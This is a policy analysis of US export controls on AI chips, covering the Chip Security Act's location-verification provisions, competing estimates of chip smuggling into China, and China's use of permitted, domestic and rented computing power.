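Congress has been working on a location requirement since May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, and a bipartisan group of House members introduced a version on May 15 (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The House version (*Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have made Commerce require location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days.

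The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In November, Mollenkamp reported that a proposed amendment to the Senate's defense bill included chip security requirements. Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

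On December 8, House Republicans released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to the Hindustan Times. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that businesses would have to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill before it became law.

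Bill Huizenga, the Republican sponsor in the House, had offered a detailed version in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the details since. Under his text, Commerce would have a year to issue a final rule requiring a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms:

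- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location tests with a landmark server
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country

Location tests are therefore optional, although they were the main requirement in the original bill. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept written statements from an American cloud company that runs its own data centers but require location tests from a little-known buyer in Southeast Asia.

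The requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it wouldn't automatically cover the large number of chips already abroad. The text also defines the forbidden destinations as countries, mainly those under a US arms embargo, so a mechanism that met this definition could still miss a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticized the March version because it called for "periodic" inspections rather than random or short-notice ones. The June text uses the same word. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could move or borrow servers before they arrived. To prevent this, Commerce would have to write unannounced visits into its rule.

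Rehman also objected to the deadlines. Congress has extended the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to a year. If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, companies might not have to comply until December 2027. Commerce would have until late 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and could take another two years to require them.

The June text is also weaker on reporting. The March version required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted, but under the June text the rule "may" include this requirement. Without such reports, BIS might never learn which chips had stopped responding.

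### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia describes its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. The worry is that hackers could exploit such features and that foreign customers wouldn't trust chips that had them.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but this overstates the clause it relies on. The clause states that nothing in the act may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. So the act would neither require nor forbid kill switches.

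The reply is more convincing on what a location test involves. The chip only has to sign a number and return it, which doesn't require giving anyone access to the owner's data or the power to turn the chip off. Some risk remains, because any software that answers outside messages can have flaws. The June text would require Commerce to analyze whether stronger mechanisms might introduce new vulnerabilities, but that analysis could come a year after the first requirement took effect.

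The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions.

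Nvidia's own products lend some support to Foster's account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. But customers who use such a tool want it to work, so their use of it doesn't show that a location test would hold up against an owner trying to defeat it. On that point, the association's word "untested" is fair. Commerce could settle much of the argument by hiring experts to try to fake the location of chips in a few data centers in a public trial.

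The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would spend most of their time writing rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports. Commerce would need a larger budget to send many more of its own officers to check on chips that don't report their location.

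### What Congress could learn from location reports

The June text would allow Commerce to keep a record of the location and current end user of every exported AI chip the act covers, and to require companies to supply the information. Section 1761(h) of ECRA would apply to the new act, so Congress could request the record the same way it can request license files.

A committee could use the record of location reports to find out what share of the chips in each country had responded in the past month. Commerce could then inspect a random sample of chips, including some that had responded and some that hadn't. The inspections would provide an estimate of how many chips were missing without relying on which smugglers investigators happened to catch. But the text only permits Commerce to keep this record, so members who want the estimate would have to make the record mandatory or persuade the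 department to create it.

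## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Nobody has checked a random sample of exported chips, so researchers estimate total smuggling from press reports, court papers and online advertisements. The most recent full estimate is about 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. The true number could plausibly be less than half or more than twice that. The main estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover the period since BIS began licensing H200 sales.

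Some researchers count chips and others count computing power. The usual unit for computing power is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. An older A100 counts as about 0.3 and a newer B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. Smugglers who shift toward newer chips can therefore double the computing power they deliver with the same number of chips.

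### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands, but it saw reasons to expect larger and better organized smuggling later (CNAS, 2023). Journalists then found brokers who described single orders of 2,000 chips or more. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS released the paper in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), so a figure of 140,000 credited to IAPS is the same estimate.

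The model has two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers outside China and pass them to vendors inside it. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, buy chips in bulk from server makers or Nvidia, and send part of the stock to China.

| Input | Basis | Range used |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors in China | Reporters found about 70 and confirmed 25; the authors' own search found a similar number | 38 to 150 |
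| Chips each vendor sells per month | Press reports averaging about 200 chips a year, plus some much larger single orders | 17 to 1,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | A rough count of cloud companies in four countries; a judgment that at most a quarter smuggle | 1 to 10 |
| Chips each front buys per year | A judgment that fronts would keep orders small enough to avoid press coverage | 10,000 to 100,000 |
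| Share of those chips sent to China | A judgment about how many chips a front must keep to look genuine | 40% to 99% |

Of the model's inputs, only the number of vendors is close to an observed figure. For the first route, the model multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells per month, and then by 12. The geometric midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which gives 117,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist estimated a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale in 2024, a 20 percent chance that they used both, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

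The first method's estimate depends far more on sales per vendor than on any other input. If each vendor sells 130 chips a month, raising the number of vendors from 38 to 150 raises the estimate from about 59,000 chips to 234,000. If there are 75 vendors, raising each vendor's monthly sales from 17 chips to 1,000 raises the estimate from about 15,000 to 900,000.

Vendors in press reports sold an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the range for sales. If every vendor had sold that many, the first route would have brought in only about 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist assumed higher sales because reporters had found individual deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters. That is reasonable, since a few very large sellers would pull up the average, but most of the 140,000 chips in the estimate come from their judgment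 about sales, which nobody has measured.

Later cases look more like the second route, to which the paper gave much less weight. The Supermicro case and the suspicions about Megaspeed both involve a large buyer in Southeast Asia.

### How random draws produce a range

Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the same calculation many times with different inputs. One run might use 60 vendors selling 40 chips a month each, for a total of 28,800 chips a year. Another might use 110 vendors selling 300 a month each, for a total of 396,000. The simulation uses the values that Grunewald and Fist consider likely more often.

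After thousands of draws, the computer sorts the results from lowest to highest. The middle result is the median. Removing the lowest and highest 5 percent leaves the 90 percent range, which for this model runs from about 17,000 to about 780,000.

Running more draws reduces random variation in the result but adds no evidence. The 90 percent range is only as reliable as the assumed input ranges. If the true average was 5 chips a month per vendor, running more draws would not reveal the mistake.

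### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

*Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by the research group Epoch AI, estimates smuggling in two ways, by the number of chips that left lawful supply chains and by the number that vendors sold in China. In principle the two estimates should match, because every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful owner and reach a Chinese one.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed the diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations. The list comes to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases dominate it. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000. Epoch AI then made three adjustments:

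1. It allowed for chips that never reached China. It assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia had been unable to find.
2. It reduced the total by about 20 percent in case some reports were false or exaggerated.
3. It scaled the total up for smuggling that nobody had detected, on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about 25 percent of it.

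A simplified calculation uses the middle value for the two big cases, which reduces the list's total to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting 20 percent leaves 152,000, and dividing that by 25 percent gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation produced a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table shows how much changing one assumption affects the simplified result.

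| Assumption changed | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected: 80% or 10% | 190,000 | 1,520,000 |
| Missing Megaspeed chips that reached China: none or all | 430,000 | 780,000 |
| Supermicro servers that reached China: $1.25 billion or $2.5 billion | 490,000 | 720,000 |
| Accuracy of the reports: 61% or 94% | 460,000 | 710,000 |

The detection rate is the most important input and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33 percent. It argued that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That argument fits schemes like the Supermicro one. But tax inspectors can demand records from the people they suspect, and American investigators often can't demand them from a broker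 in Malaysia or Shenzhen, so the true rate could be well below 25 percent.

The Supermicro assumption is also disputable. Prosecutors specifically alleged that $510 million of servers went to China, and using that amount would lower the simplified result to about 360,000. Epoch AI used a higher figure because the indictment also alleges that the Southeast Asian buyer could not store or use so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went to China.

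Epoch AI's second estimate follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. It widens the range for the number of vendors in 2025 to between 20 and 200 because fewer journalists counted them that year. It also allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the US ban on the H20 gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers. It assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom a reporter could find. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

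The published figure is a weighted average of the two estimates, with more weight on the first. Its median is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is higher than that of either estimate alone, because the average is very low only when both estimates are low in the same draw. The combined range is probably somewhat too narrow, because the estimates share some sources and their errors may therefore be related. For example, two brokers known as William and Mike are on both lists.

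### Do the estimates disagree?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, gives a third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents. This total combines the CNAS median for 2024, counting each chip as one H100, with the article's own simulation for 2025.

Epoch AI converted all three estimates into both units. The brackets contain the 90 percent ranges.

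| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates roughly agree on the number of chips. Epoch AI's medians are 24 percent higher for 2024 and 30 percent higher for 2025, which are small differences given how wide the ranges are. Its medians for computing power are 54 percent higher in both years because it assumed that smugglers handled newer models, with Blackwells making up about half the chips in 2025. If that is right, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled.

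The agreement among the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and half of Epoch AI's method uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, the error affects all three estimates to some degree. The most independent evidence is Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, but its total has to be multiplied by roughly four to account for undetected smuggling.

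Two narrower estimates in dollars are compatible with these totals. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* describes a Financial Times estimate for three months of 2025, based on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge. Epoch AI converts that $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of its own average quarterly estimate for 2025. The Malaysian trade gap that Juniewicz found would represent at most about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, but it covers only one route.

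Newer allegations could raise the totals. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report in The Information, a technology publication, based on two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. They said she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smugglers over two years. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

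It is also unclear how much the discovery of a large smuggling network should raise the total. The Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. In Epoch AI's model, adding 240,000 detected chips and changing nothing else would raise the estimate by around 770,000. But finding such a large network would suggest that less smuggling remains hidden, so the assumed detection rate should rise as well.

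### Checking against production and data-center capacity

Total production doesn't rule out any of these estimates. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that leading designers have sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The median smuggling estimate is about 3 percent of that total, and the top of the range is about 8 percent. At $30,000 each, 466,000 chips would cost $14 billion, equal to 40 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the August–October 2024 quarter.

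For the same reason, nobody can calculate how many chips were smuggled by subtracting every known owner's chips from total production. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction to its ownership data, because Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The error was around 1 million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate of smuggling.

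Data-center capacity is a better check on individual buyers. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-center capacity. A buyer that can't power its servers has probably sent them elsewhere, resold them or put them in storage, and investigators can find out which.

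The same check works poorly inside China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 466,000 chips would use about 700 megawatts. A single site of that size would be conspicuous, but smugglers' customers could spread the chips over hundreds of buildings.

### Anonymous sellers, double counting and Nvidia's denials

Much of the evidence comes from people who sell banned goods and have reasons to exaggerate their stock. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 advertisements for servers and 75 for individual chips. Listings that gave quantities averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applying those averages to every listing gives a stock of about 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist called these data "patchy and likely unreliable" and accepted that some listings were probably fake. They treated the listings mainly as evidence that a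 market exists.

The search covered only H100 and H200 products, which are stronger evidence of smuggling than A100s. Chinese companies could have stockpiled A100s before the October 2022 controls, but Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2023, when those controls already applied. An H100 in China is therefore hard to explain as old stock.

Open documents alone support a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, the shipments and purchases total about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's total. C4ADS wrote that its findings "almost certainly understate" the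 true volume, since it counted only chips named in documents. Its count is therefore a minimum, and the larger estimates rely heavily on allegations and extrapolation to go beyond it.

Double counting could inflate the estimates. One vendor may run several online shops, or sell chips to another vendor who resells them. Epoch AI couldn't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times investigation were also in the Supermicro case. It avoided the worst of the double counting by averaging its two estimates instead of adding them.

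Epoch AI's list of diversion cases may still count some servers twice. It treats Megaspeed and the buyer of the Supermicro servers as separate companies, which they appear to be. But in December 2026, after Epoch AI had published the list, prosecutors alleged that the Supermicro defendants had also ordered servers for Megaspeed. Any of those servers included in both cases should be counted only once.

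Nvidia disputes the Megaspeed part altogether. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of them, and Jensen Huang has said Nvidia "counted every one". However, Nvidia had told US officials that it visited eight data-center operators, and two of them denied having any Megaspeed servers.

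Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero, so it already covers the possibility that Nvidia is right. If Nvidia is right, the simplified calculation falls from 610,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents. The total would remain that high because it would still include the Supermicro case.

Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives chip companies little incentive to find out where their distributors' chips end up, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. Nvidia's broader denials are therefore weak evidence that smuggling is rare, even if they are sincere.

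The authors also expect their model's estimates to understate how difficult large-scale smuggling is, because they concentrated on the ways it could succeed.

### Records that would narrow the range

Serial numbers matched to locations would help most, because they could replace the guess about undetected smuggling with a measurement. Suppose inspectors looked for 1,000 randomly chosen servers sold to Southeast Asian buyers and couldn't find 100. Between 8 and 12 percent of all such servers would then probably be missing. The top of that range is 1.5 times the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's range. Some missing servers would turn out to be outside China, so investigators would still have to trace a portion of them.

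Grunewald and Fist drafted a rule that would create the necessary list, and they believe BIS could adopt it under its existing powers. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips over three months, where a foreign place or company was involved, would report each chip's serial number, new owner and new address to BIS. Smugglers would lie or stay silent, but investigators would learn from the last truthful report where a chip's trail ended. Without waiting for the rule, a committee could ask Nvidia and the server makers for the serial numbers and delivery addresses they already have.

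Server makers' customer lists would be the next most useful record, because they would show how many little-known companies had bought thousands of chips. Grunewald and Fist had to guess that number for their second route. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a report from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes collecting more information after the sale as well. Under its proposal, only preapproved shipping companies could carry the chips, and they would have to use digital freight documents and report to BIS.

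Warranty and repair requests would reveal less about chips already in China. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large groups of smuggled chips, so their owners have little reason to contact the company. They can also turn to independent repair shops. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the computer hardware site GamersNexus, found such shops in China salvaging parts from banned Nvidia products.

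Repair records could still help investigators find suspicious buyers outside China. A cloud company running 20,000 chips will have some that fail, so if it has requested almost no repairs in a year, the chips may be somewhere else.

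## Evidence on substitution: permitted chips, Chinese chips and rented computing

Smuggling probably accounts for a minority of China's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese companies got the rest by importing permitted chips and buying from Chinese chip designers. Some also rent computing in other countries, which involves no imports.

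### Permitted chips

Chinese buyers generally needed no license for the A800 and H800 until October 2023, or for the H20 until April 2025, so BIS has no license files on those sales. The best record is Nvidia's sales ledger, which should give the model, quantity, buyer and delivery date for each order. Revenue by country is a poor substitute. Fortune reported that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025 but took in $2.8 billion from customers with Chinese billing addresses, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Much of that money presumably came from gaming chips and other products that needed no license.

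Outsiders have to estimate chip sales from Nvidia's financial reports. Epoch AI estimates that the A800 and H800 made up about 20 percent of Nvidia's AI computing revenue while their export was legal, and the H20 about 13 percent. The table multiplies Nvidia's revenue by those shares and divides by typical prices. For early 2025, it uses the H20 sales figure that Nvidia (2025) disclosed.

| Chip and period | Revenue | Assumed price | Approximate number of chips |
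|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, February 2023 to the October 2023 rule | At most $7.8 billion | $12,000 (A800) or $30,000 (H800) | At most 650,000 if all were A800s, or 260,000 if all were H800s |
| H20, February 2024 to January 2025 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 | 1,090,000 |
| H20, late January to April 9, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 400,000 |

The 2023 revenue is an upper limit because the 20 percent share is applied to a full fiscal year, even though BIS restricted both chips before the year ended. The H20 estimate for 2024 is close to one that Reuters attributed to analysts, about 1 million chips and more than $12 billion.

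The early 2025 figures may reflect stockpiling before a ban. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in less than 11 weeks, and the license requirement then stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion. The combined $7.1 billion for the quarter was more than twice the previous year's quarterly average of $3.3 billion.

But H20 sales had been growing fast. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* cites an estimate by the analyst Claus Aasholm that they rose 50 percent every quarter in 2024. At that rate, a year with $13.3 billion in sales would have included $5.5 billion in its last quarter, and sales would have reached $8.3 billion in the quarter after. The $7.1 billion is below that, so that growth could explain it. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 may also have increased demand for chips suited to inference.

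As with chipmaking machines, a committee would need to know both when the chips were delivered and when buyers began using them. Public estimates of A800 and H800 sales are broad shares of revenue, so they can't show whether sales jumped in the last weeks before the October 2023 rule.

### How many H200s is an H20 worth?

The answer depends on what the buyer does with it. The figures below come from Nvidia's published specifications.

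| | H20 | H200 | H20 as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 15% |
| 32-bit operations per second | 44 trillion | 67 trillion | 66% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second | 83% |
| Memory capacity | 96 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes | 68% |

An H200 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20 at 8-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* gives a slightly lower ratio, "almost 6x". A million H20s would replace about 150,000 H200s on a task limited by arithmetic speed, but about 830,000 on a task limited by memory bandwidth.

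Training is mostly limited by arithmetic, because the chip does many calculations on each piece of data it reads. Writing an answer depends more on memory speed, because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, reading them once takes at least 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 14.6 on an H200, so a single user would hardly notice the difference.

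A company that serves many users at once can use each read from memory for all of them. This adds calculations without adding much reading, so the H20 falls behind the H200. In the time each chip takes to read one byte, the H20 can do about 74 8-bit operations and the H200 about 412. In principle, a task that needs fewer than 74 operations per byte runs 83 percent as fast on the H20 as on the H200, and one that needs more than 412 runs only 15 percent as fast. Most real workloads also lose time to communication between chips, so these figures are limits rather than forecasts.

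The H100-equivalent, the unit in most smuggling estimates, measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. By that measure, the 1.5 million H20s in the table equal about 225,000 H100s, but by memory bandwidth they equal about 1.8 million, because an H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index for inference that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A committee should therefore ask for the number of chips by model and do its own conversions.

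The 32-bit figure matters because BIS restricts exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, and by the House Select Committee on the CCP's calculation, about 4,550 H20s are enough to make one. In his July 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had reportedly trained a model called Hunyuan-Large on H20s and had "almost certainly" used a cluster of that size. If so, the use may have been prohibited even though the chip was permitted. Sales records could show whether Tencent bought enough chips, but data center records would be needed to show that it connected them.

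### Chinese-made chips

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI cards shipped in China in 2025, including 1.65 million from Chinese companies. The figures come from Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. The row for other Chinese companies is the Chinese total minus Huawei's and T-Head's shipments.

| Supplier | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
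| T-Head, owned by Alibaba | 256,000 | 6% |
| Other Chinese companies | 582,000 | 15% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |

These shares don't measure computing power. Nvidia lawfully sold perhaps half a million H20s in China in 2025, nearly all before the April license requirement, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling that year is 280,000 chips. Together these chips make up little more than a third of the 2.2 million, so IDC probably also counted many weaker Nvidia cards. That would make Nvidia's share of computing power hard to infer from its share of cards.

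IDC's figure for Huawei is also hard to reconcile with an official estimate. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year, a quarter of the number IDC says it shipped. The two figures may cover different products. Huawei may also have shipped chips containing parts it had obtained earlier from abroad.

There is good evidence that Huawei had foreign-made parts. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China cited an examination by the analysis firm TechInsights of the 910C, then Huawei's leading AI chip. The examination found that TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea had made the critical components. Moolenaar wrote that TSMC had produced nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. Each 910C combines two processor chips, so that supply was enough for at most about 1.5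 million 910Cs, and fewer if some chips were defective or went into other products.

A 910C made this way appears in market figures as a Chinese product, but a shell company got its processors by evading the controls, so it counts as both substitution and diversion. The stock of these processors is also finite, so high shipments in 2025 don't prove that Chinese factories could make that many. TSMC's production records and the memory makers' sales records would show how much Huawei obtained and when. Congress is more likely to get those records than any from Huawei.

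Once the foreign parts run out, Huawei will depend on SMIC for processors and on companies such as CXMT for memory. The letter argues that controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory have kept both from producing key components at scale. It cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. The letter also calls Huawei's planned 910D, which SMIC would make with an older process, a step backward. Moolenaar took that as a tacit admission of weakness, though a company might accept a weaker chip to control its supply.

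White House officials were more impressed with Huawei. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in the letter, they expected production of the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026, and this expectation contributed to the decision to allow H200 sales. They also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. CloudMatrix can match or beat the Nvidia system, but it uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. The number of chips is the more important comparison because China is short of chips rather than electricity.

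Moolenaar asked Commerce to explain by January 15, 2026, what evidence it had for the H200 decision. There is no full-year figure for 2026 shipments yet to show which forecast was closer. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

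### Do the restrictions build up Nvidia's rivals?

Jensen Huang has long argued that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will pay for the growth of Chinese alternatives. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market partly supports his argument. The company says it had 95 percent before the restrictions, and IDC put its share at 55 percent for 2025.

Moolenaar argued the opposite in his July 2025 letter. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a ban on the H20 can't shift many orders to it, and Chinese developers end up with fewer chips. The H200 applications fit this view, since Nvidia's December 2025 request to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone would be hard to explain if Chinese chips were plentiful.

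The two arguments are partly about different periods. A shortage of factories can limit Huawei this year while the money from guaranteed customers pays for more factories later. Nvidia might also have lost Chinese customers without any US ban. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* reported in 2024 that Beijing was encouraging companies to buy from Huawei first. But Beijing might not have pushed as hard if Washington had never restricted chips.

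Prices can't separate the arguments, since a ban would raise the price of Chinese chips in either case. In 2024 distributors sold the H20 for about 100,000 yuan, while Huawei's 910B could cost more than 120,000. That premium could reflect scarcity, official pressure to buy Chinese, or a real preference for the product. Quantities would be more informative:

- **Spare capacity before a ban.** If Huawei had unsold chips or SMIC had idle production lines in early 2025, the H20 ban could have sent them business at once. Long waiting lists would mean that it couldn't.
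- **Output afterward.** Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and IDC has it shipping 812,000 AI chips in 2025. This looks like a response to the ban until one allows for the processors from TSMC. Manufacturing dates on the components would show how much of the increase came from new Chinese production.
- **Investment plans.** If SMIC or its customers approved new factories because of a ban, Huang would have a strong case even if output didn't rise for several years.

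Congress can't easily get Chinese production plans, but equipment makers know which factories bought machines and when. Commerce could also give a committee its estimates of Huawei's output for each year, with the supporting evidence. This would be more useful than a single forecast.

### Rented computing

Shipment data are least useful when a Chinese company rents chips abroad. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys servers with 1,000 H200s from a manufacturer in Taiwan and rents them to a laboratory in Beijing. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, Malaysia records an import, and the server maker's papers list the cloud company as the end user. These records are accurate, but they don't show the rental. The laboratory sends its data and receives its trained model over the internet, so no customs agency records the transfer. Inspections and location tests wouldn't reveal the rental either.

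For years BIS held that providing computing capacity through the cloud wasn't subject to the export regulations. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm alert, traces that position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

If the Beijing laboratory had bought the servers through its Malaysian subsidiary instead of renting them, the seller would have needed a license under the headquarters requirement. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported questions about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license. The shipping papers for a lawful rental and an unlicensed purchase could look almost the same, since both would name a Malaysian company. Ownership records and the rental contract would show which had taken place.

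In one reported arrangement, at least two companies stood between the chips and their user. Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that Nvidia later blocked, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A delivery record for that building might list YTL or Speedmatrix, but there would be no reason for it to list Alibaba.

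Rentals also distort national totals of computing power. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. A chip in Johor, Malaysia, presumably counts toward Malaysia's total even if a Chinese company rents it. The estimate therefore reflects the hardware in China better than the computing power available to Chinese developers.

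No public figure shows how much computing Chinese AI companies rent. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how they lawfully rent it. The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. By early November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European cloud companies too, so a data request limited to Southeast Asia would no longer cover the market (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

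### The November 2026 rule

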